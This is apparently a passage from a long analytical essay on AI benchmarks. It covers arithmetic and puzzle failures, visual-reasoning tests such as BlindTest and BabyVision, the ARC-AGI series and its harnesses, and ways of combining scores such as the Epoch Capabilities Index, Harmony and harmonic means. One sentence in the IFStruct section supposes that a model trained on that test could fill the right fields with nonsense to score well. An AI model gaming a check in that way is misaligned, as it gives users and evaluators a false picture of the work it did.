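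This is good evidence that a sharp fall needn't mean that reasoning has broken down. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many shapes. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt told the model to follow a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

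Some errors in the original Hanoi experiment remain puzzling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. The rules are the same in both cases, so the number of moves already made can't be the only factor.

### Rare tasks and rare formats

Length also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct Hanoi moves but couldn't solve a River Crossing puzzle with 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few examples. That is an odd explanation for the version with three pairs, which is the classic size of the jealous husbands puzzle. Lawsen's explanation seems more likely. Every Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while some other puzzles require a search among many possible moves.

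*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of rarity more clearly, using ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was unlikely. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. The same group later found large improvements on rare tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, but o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

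Binary addition may be another example. All three models that Raju and Netrapalli tested did worse on it than on decimal addition, even though its rules are simpler. This may be because binary addition is much rarer in ordinary text, but it is also easy to lose track of position in a long row of ones and zeros.

Gu and colleagues attribute high scores on JSON to how common it is in training data. Their results support this only in part. The YAML items involve nearly the same tasks, and the six open models scored on average less than two points lower on them than on JSON. The comparison between Org and Markdown supports the explanation better. Org is much rarer, the two formats share the same kinds of task, and all six models scored lower on Org, by about 7 points on average. However, the gap could also arise because Org uses asterisks for both headings and bold text, while the Markdown items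 use different symbols for the two.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

If a task is hard because the model doesn't know a format or what the question expects, an explanation in the prompt should help. Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on their hard items:

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average gain over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 11.2 | |
| A written procedure for finding the answer | 54.2 | 15.7 | 5 points |
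| Three short solved examples | 49.7 | 12.5 | 2 points |
| Three ordinary solved examples | 69.5 | 53.0 | 20 points |

The jump for Gemini 1.5 Pro means its score of 11.2 badly understated what it could do. Gu and colleagues say the short examples were too simple to teach the reasoning that harder items need. Another possibility is that longer examples show a model that it has to copy out a long answer in full, which a short example can't make clear.

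In the Hanoi experiments, by contrast, the written algorithm made no difference. The models probably knew the method already, so describing it again did not prevent slips. But changing the notation can prevent slips. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that each digit carried a label for its place (for example, 4,072 becomes 4x³ + 0x² + 7x + 2). With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

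### Hardness that training removes

Training can also make a hard task easier, as Liquid AI found with IFStruct, its all-or-nothing test of whether JSON or YAML output follows a requested structure. A generator produces the test's items, so the company could make similar practice items and keep them separate from the test. It used these to train its small model, LFM2.5-350M, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. The table shows the company's own results for that model and for the best of the other models it tested.

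| Test | Small model before training | After training | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFStruct | 21.1 | 44.9 | 95.9 |
| StructEval, five text formats | 43.8 | 46.0 | 80.2 |
| Structured Output Benchmark, text only | 56.1 | 68.0 | 85.1 |

On IFStruct, the trained model overtook Qwen3.5-4B, which is more than ten times its size and scored 36.3. The smaller model's low score before training was therefore partly due to a lack of practice with this kind of request. But training closed only about a third of its gap to Gemma, which has about 90 times as many parameters. More or better training might have closed more of the gap, so it is unclear how much of the rest is due to size.

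The model also gained 12 points on the Structured Output Benchmark, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to do well on one test. It gained only about 2 points on the StructEval subset, which is small enough to be noise. That subset includes CSV, TOML and XML, which IFStruct doesn't cover. Practice on IFStruct also couldn't teach the model which of several valid XML layouts matches StructEval's answer key.

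Since IFStruct ignores content, a model could learn to fill the right fields with nonsense. Liquid AI recommends adding a measure of quality when training on the test. This model's higher score on the Structured Output Benchmark, which checks values, is some evidence that its answers did not get worse.

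## Experiments on visual tasks and grid puzzles

Suppose a model has to redraw a flowchart from a picture in TikZ, turned by 90 degrees. It has to read the boxes and arrows, work out where each one goes after the turn, and write code that puts them there. Researchers can't tell from a wrong drawing which of these steps failed, so they design tests that leave some of them out. A question about the original picture mainly tests reading. Giving the model the flowchart as a list of coordinates removes the need to read an image, and describing the finished layout leaves only the code to write.

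### Reading simple shapes

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tests reading almost on its own. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks that involve lines, circles, squares and letters and require no special knowledge or planning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the four commercial models tested, with circles and pentagons listed separately.

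| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 75.9 | 90.8 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 92.1 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8 | 74.2 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 77.7 |
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.3 | 41.6 | 75.4 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 39.6 | 74.3 |
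| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33.3 | 53.2 | 58.2 |

The four models averaged 58 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, 78 percent. The researchers expected people to score 100.

The most informative experiment changed only the spacing between shapes or letters. When they were further apart, most models improved, and some reached almost 100 percent. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 points on counting circles. Many of the original errors must therefore have come from trouble seeing shapes that overlap or nearly touch. The best reasoning model of the time scored slightly below the best ordinary model in that comparison, so reasoning at length didn't help.

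Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also investigated where the information gets lost. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns the image into numbers, which a language model then uses to write the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of two small open models. It solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47 percent accuracy, so the encoders had kept the necessary detail and the language models had failed to use it. However, the classifier was trained on exactly these tasks, unlike the language models. The result also doesn't show where GPT-4o or Claude went wrong, because outsiders can't examine their encoders.

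### BabyVision and later tests

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, many of them modelled on children's textbooks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best of the 12 models in the results, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 with 30.2. The scores by type vary much more:

| Type of puzzle | Items | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 |
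|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 9 | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 11.1 |
| Connect the lines | 19 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Find the same | 17 | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Count 3D blocks | 22 | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| 3D views | 27 | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Cube unfolding | 12 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Paper folding | 12 | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Mirroring patterns | 10 | 88.9 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
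| Rotation patterns | 10 | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

The item counts here are calculated from the published percentages. One puzzle is worth 11 points on lines observation and 10 on rotation, so many of the differences between models could be chance. The counts also show that the published table swaps two of Gemini's category averages. The correct averages are 53.7 for spotting fine differences and 46.2 for spatial perception.

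Even so, the gap between adults and models is far too large to be noise. When asked to count 3D blocks, some of them hidden behind others, adults made no mistakes, while no model got more than about a fifth right.

The comparison with children is weaker. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to groups of 20 children from one school. According to the chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds averaged about 40 percent, six-year-olds about 65 and Gemini 3 Pro about 45. The three-year-olds evidently found the puzzles hard, although Chen and colleagues say in their summary that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. Gemini answered about one more question correctly than the three-year-olds and about four fewer than the six-year-olds.

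Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words and lose detail in the process. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, but switched to another line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. This explanation fits the BlindTest results, but it rests mainly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

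These scores date from January 2026, and the models of late 2026 probably do better. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page of benchmark results, includes scores on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as contour maps and survival curves. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra 71.0, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 46.2. Fable 5.1 solved 88 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so a model that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily good at reading charts. Chartography also requires professional knowledge, which makes it a less direct test of reading images than BlindTest. The prompts in Humanity's First Exam need no such knowledge, but errors in visual perception still accounted for most of the wrong answers in November 2026.

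### The same puzzle as text and as an image

In BabyVision's rotation and folding puzzles, a model has to read the picture and then apply a transformation, so a low score could come from either step. Chen and colleagues suggest that models do fairly well on rotation because it follows a discrete rule that the models can put into words. Mirroring follows an equally simple rule, but the best score on it was only 50. With ten puzzles of each type, however, the difference from rotation is only two puzzles.

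Giving models the same puzzle as text removes the need to read an image. Grid puzzles suit this well, because a digit can stand for the colour of each square. The best-known ones come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle, with dots for the background and only one example pair:

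```
Example before    Example after    New grid
. 2 . .           . . . .          6 6 6 6
. . . .           . . . .          . . . .
4 4 4 .           4 4 4 .          . 1 1 .
. . . .           . . . .          . . . .
. . 8 8           . . . .          . . . 3
```

The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes, which leaves the pair of 1s. But "remove the two smallest shapes" also fits the example and leaves the row of 6s. Real ARC puzzles have several examples to rule out such alternatives, though not always successfully.

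In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles that each focus on one idea, such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside". The models received the puzzles once as digits and once as images. In both cases, they had to write the finished grid as digits and state the rule in words, and a single wrong square meant no credit. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with and without the option to run Python code.

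| Model | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People who saw the puzzles as images and filled in the grids with an editor scored 73 percent. An earlier comparison, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), raised the objection that testing people with pictures and models with text might be unfair. The format made a large difference for o3, which scored higher than people when given text but far lower when given the same images they saw.

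Despite the drop, the models could have read most squares correctly. If a model got each square of a 10-by-10 grid right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get only about 5 percent of such grids entirely right. Models also often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped o3 because it let the model measure the image with computer vision software, which is further evidence that reading the image was the bottleneck.

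### Correct answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues then classified the stated rules by hand. About 27 percent of o3's correct grids in the text version came with a rule that was wrong or that worked but missed the intended idea. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. In a puzzle like the one above, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the rarest colours, put their digits in order and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right one.

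Such rules use facts that are irrelevant to the puzzle, because the digits are arbitrary labels for colours. A model that relies on these rules would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

The difference between o3 and people is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. Counting only correct grids with an intended rule, o3 solved at most about 55 percent of the puzzles. People solved between 54 and 68 percent, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended ones. People probably did better, but perhaps not by much. The models' stated rules also varied between attempts, and when the researchers ran the models three times on 48 puzzles, only a little over half of the puzzles got the same classification every time.

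With images, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 5.8 percent. It therefore got the grid wrong in at least three quarters of the cases where it had found the rule. The accuracy score overstated what models understood from text and understated what they understood from images.

### Drawing and checking the result

Gemini's wrong grids could come from misreading the new grid or from a mistake in writing the answer. Errors in diagram code are ambiguous in the same way, and the code can also be valid but draw the wrong thing. In TikZ, two boxes that are each 3 centimetres wide overlap by 1 centimetre if their centres are 2 centimetres apart. TikZ allows boxes to overlap, so it reports no error. A model that writes the code in one go has to work out every position without seeing the picture.

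StructEval's Mermaid and TikZ scores don't measure how often valid code draws the wrong picture, since they also count code that fails to run. A cleaner experiment would give the model exact coordinates in one version of a task and only a description in the other. If valid code were accurate with the coordinates but not with the description alone, the difficulty would lie in planning the layout.

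Models also struggle when they draw their answers directly, without code. Chen and colleagues turned 280 of the BabyVision puzzles into tasks for image generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture, for instance by tracing a route. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3 percent. The paper's introduction mentions promising gains in visual tracking, but Nano Banana Pro scored 6.7 percent in that category, and all three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. Gemini 3 Pro, answering in words, had scored 43.4 percent on visual tracking. The two tests differ in their tasks and marking, but these results don't suggest that having to answer in words was the main obstacle.

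Showing a model its rendered drawing can help it correct misplaced elements in the code, but only if it can see the fault. The 2024 models tested in BlindTest often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped, so they would have missed many of the defects that matter in a diagram. A blank page or a missing box should be much easier to notice.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) tested a related check on ARC puzzles. The model applied the rule in text, and the system then drew the answer as an image and checked whether the change matched the examples. The paper argues that images are better for seeing the overall pattern and text for changing exact squares, and that models are poor at finding their own mistakes when they check in the same format they worked in. Training one model to find the rule from images and another to apply it in text gave a 3.5 percent improvement over training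 on text alone. The gain supports dividing the work this way, but it is modest, and grids are much simpler to render and inspect than diagrams.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has had two successors, both from the foundation ARC Prize. Chollet's original set had 1,000 puzzles, 800 of them public, on grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. According to ARC Prize, he suspected that existing methods couldn't easily beat it, and for years they couldn't. The 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85 percent, but the winning program reached only about 54 percent. It used a language model that trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. People averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set.

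Reasoning models ended this plateau in late 2024. According to Beger and colleagues, an early version of o3 scored 76 percent at low effort and 88 percent at high effort. In a survey of ARC methods, Vahdati and colleagues (2026) put the cost per puzzle at $4,500 for o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2 about a year later. They attribute most of the drop to sampling fewer answers in parallel, so it doesn't mean that the models became hundreds of times more efficient. By September 2026, several models scored about 98 percent.

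ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues describe in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept the format but had new and harder puzzles. It appeared in March 2025, and scores fell back almost to zero:

| Date | Solver | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Human panel | 60% | $17 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | 1% | $200 |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
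| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% | at most about $0.42 |

The first two rows come from eWeek, the third from ARC Prize, and the next two from a copy of ARC Prize's analysis on the Longterm Wiki. The solvers didn't all face the same puzzles, so small differences mean little. The last cost is a limit calculated from the contest budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 puzzles.

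ARC Prize credits the progress of 2025 to refinement loops, which propose a solution, test it, and use the errors to improve the next attempt. ARC puzzles suit this method unusually well because a program that doesn't turn every "before" grid into its "after" grid must be wrong. Poetiq built such a loop around existing models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the best contest entry of 2025 also depended on large numbers of artificial practice puzzles.

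Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams still passed 85 percent in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each puzzle as they solve it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaces still puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour numbers and a list of legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as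 the human baseline.

The best model scored 0.51 percent at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 percent in July. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

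| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal. The test is saturated when run with the adapter, but the leading models' scores still differ widely with the standard harness.

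OpenAI had made the case for the second setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing old material tripled the model's score. With both changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

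Zeng and colleagues went further by making models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent this way on the public games, compared with 13 percent in the ordinary setup. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the team reran games with scores below 80 at higher effort and kept the better result, and because the public games were open for anyone to study. But such a large rise makes it hard to argue that Sol couldn't work out the rules, and much of its difficulty must have been in keeping track of what it had learned.

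The results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The standard runs also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium effort ($48,090).

The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because they remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. For comparing companies' models, ARC Prize prefers the standard harness because all the models get the same interface, and it believes a future general AI should be able to manage with that harness.

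### What a solved version shows

Chollet wanted ARC to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much it already knows. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that specialised systems have instead turned abstraction into an optimisation problem. Several very small systems support this view. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33 percent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs $0.000035 per puzzle.

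Nobody would call either system generally intelligent, so a good ARC score is possible without general intelligence, at least in the lower part of the range. The 2026 contest winner extends the argument to high scores, because it was built for these puzzles.

General models have probably practised on similar puzzles, which makes them weaker evidence. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models used the right colour for each digit without being told which colours the digits stood for. Beger and colleagues also found preliminary signs that models relied too heavily on the usual digits on the first two versions. The test puzzles are hidden, so practice on similar puzzles is a more likely explanation than memorised answers.

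Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has its own rules, and players score higher by learning them in fewer actions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. That median is a demanding baseline because ARC Prize calculated it only from people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions, even on games that an AI could finish. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

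People still cost less per game than Astra. The benchmark has 135 games, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize tested Astra on only some of them, and Astra's best run cost $18,817, so the average was at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

These successes are also little evidence of visual ability. ARC-AGI-3 gives models its grids as numbers that stand for colours, and tests of the first two versions nearly always do the same, so a model can solve all three without reading an image. Beger and colleagues' image results are for 2025 models. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a high score on the text version doesn't show that they have.

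ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

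## Reading a subtask breakdown when judging overall capability

Models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on others, even when the tasks have little in common. This correlation is the main justification for rating a model with a single number. How much that number leaves out depends on how strong the correlation is and how the subtask scores are combined.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

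Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures the pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component explained about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model therefore scores high on this component by doing well on nearly every benchmark, and Epoch AI calls it general capability.

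The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights for tests of office work (0.42 for The Agent Company) and computer use (0.35 for OSWorld), and negative weights for video questions (−0.35), visual physics puzzles (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest were OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the ones after it looked like noise.

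Two features of the data probably make the first component look larger than it should. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which makes scores easier to predict from one another. The models also came out over more than a year, and newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on two tests would rise together even if the tests measured unrelated skills.

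Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic focused on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

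When one subtask score is out of line with the rest, the explanation depends on why subtask scores usually rise together. If the scores reflect a shared underlying ability, the most likely causes are noise or faulty marking. If they rise together only because developers tend to work on many skills at once, the developer may not have worked on that skill.

Later results suggest that such specialisation is real but can fade. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software than their overall level predicted. Their weakness in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

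### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and about 40 benchmarks on one scale, so it can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the published scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

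Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) show what the slope does. The last two rows are calculated from the formula.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

GPT-6 Astra has a value of 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a value of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The formula predicts that the two models differ by about four points on WeirdML and half a point on ARC-AGI, which is effectively saturated for both. A steep benchmark separates models well near its difficulty level but saturates quickly.

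A model can have very different scores on two benchmarks without having uneven abilities. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142 and scores 78 percent on a mock version of the AIME contest but 19 percent on FrontierMath. Most of that gap exists because FrontierMath is harder. Finding a real weakness requires comparing a model's score with those of similarly capable models on the same test.

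In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula, which uses a single number for each model's capability, explained 81 percent of the variation on average. The exceptions were again consistent with specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images.

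The index is least reliable when benchmark scores are close to zero or close to the maximum. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet and the curve is almost flat near zero. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to estimate capability from a single FrontierMath Tier 4 score. A score of 50 percent implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95 percent implies a less certain 176 ± 4.

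The statistical method that Epoch AI adopted in autumn 2026 can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI enters 99.9 instead. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice could matter because, on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, the expected score reaches 99.9 percent at an ECI of about 178 and 99.99 percent at about 189. A model's other scores limit the effect on its ECI, but less so when they are also close to 100 percent.

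People also disagree about what the units mean. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right to me, but it weakens claims about the pace of progress more than it weakens rankings. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a problem that does affect rankings. Some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

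Small leads on the ECI deserve caution. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed Astra's ECI as 166, and by November it was 169, presumably because of new data, the new method or both. Bogaart and colleagues now also give Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

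Yet Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164 on a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a higher score in one domain means a model does better there than its general level would predict. The scores can't show whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI rescales each version to grow at the same overall pace.

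### Harmony

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose reporting a second number next to the average, to show how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. Their measure, Harmony, runs from 0 to 1. It starts from each subdomain's share of the items, w, and the model's accuracy there, A, and compares A with the overall average μ:

K = exp(−((A − μ)/b)²)

K is close to 1 for subdomains near the average and close to 0 for those far from it. The bandwidth b depends on how spread out the accuracies are. Each subdomain's share, p, is w times K, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p, divided by its maximum, log k, where k is the number of subdomains. It is highest when all the shares are equal.

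Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied a subtask breakdown to 36 open models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They used a program to group items for which a model gave similar probabilities to the possible answers, rather than using the benchmarks' own categories. Biology dominated ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model that is good at biology can look good at science in general.

They also removed near-duplicate items and measured accuracy again. It changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but barely on those with high Harmony. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, since they removed up to half of the items from the least harmonious benchmarks and as little as 5 percent from the most harmonious.

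Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs across subtasks, fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in the Gemma and OLMo families. In two OLMo models, harmony dipped early in training and then rose steadily while average accuracy hardly moved, so a model's performance across subtasks can change without much change in its average.

However, the formula has a serious weakness, because a high Harmony doesn't guarantee even performance. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on microbiology and 50 percent on plant biology, and the two are equally large. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use these figures as an example of an uninformative average. But both scores are 20 points from the average of 70, so both subdomains get the same share and Harmony is exactly 1, the best possible value. Scores of 95, 95, 10 and 10 give the same result, though real benchmarks rarely split so neatly.

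A low Harmony value is also ambiguous. If one of four subdomains has 97 percent of the items and the others have 1 percent each, Harmony is about 0.12 even for a model that is equally good at all four. Listing the subtask scores and item counts avoids both problems.

### Arithmetic and harmonic means

Suppose one model scores 95, 95, 95 and 10 on four subtasks and another scores 74, 74, 74 and 73. Both have an arithmetic mean of 73.75. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, is about 30 for the first model and 74 for the second. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses a harmonic mean.

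If jobs are spread evenly over the four subtasks, the arithmetic mean is the share a model completes at the first attempt. The harmonic mean is the number of jobs completed per attempt if someone repeats every job until it succeeds. The first model needs about 1.05 attempts for each job it is good at and 10 for each job it is bad at. That averages 3.3 attempts per job, which gives a harmonic mean of 30 percent. This interpretation assumes that attempts are independent, but agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

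A project may also need all four skills to work in sequence. If failures are independent, the first model completes such a project 8.6 percent of the time and the second 29.6 percent. Neither mean gives these figures, but the harmonic mean ranks the models correctly.

The argument for the harmonic mean is that it stops a developer from hiding a serious weakness behind high scores on easy tasks. Raising the first model's weak score from 10 to 20 lifts its harmonic mean from 30 to 49, while raising one of its 95s to 100 adds only about 0.1. The same changes raise the arithmetic mean by 2.5 and 1.25 points.

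This sensitivity is also a reason not to use the harmonic mean. If the weak subtask has ten items, a single lucky answer raises its score from 10 to 20 and the harmonic mean by those 19 points. If the subtask's score is low because correct answers were marked wrong, that defect pulls down the model's overall score too. The harmonic mean is also zero whenever any subtask score is zero. I would use it only when the subtasks are all large, well checked and necessary, and use the arithmetic mean otherwise.

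### The October 2026 Intelligence Index

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each carry a quarter of the weight. This version added two tests and removed three. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index.

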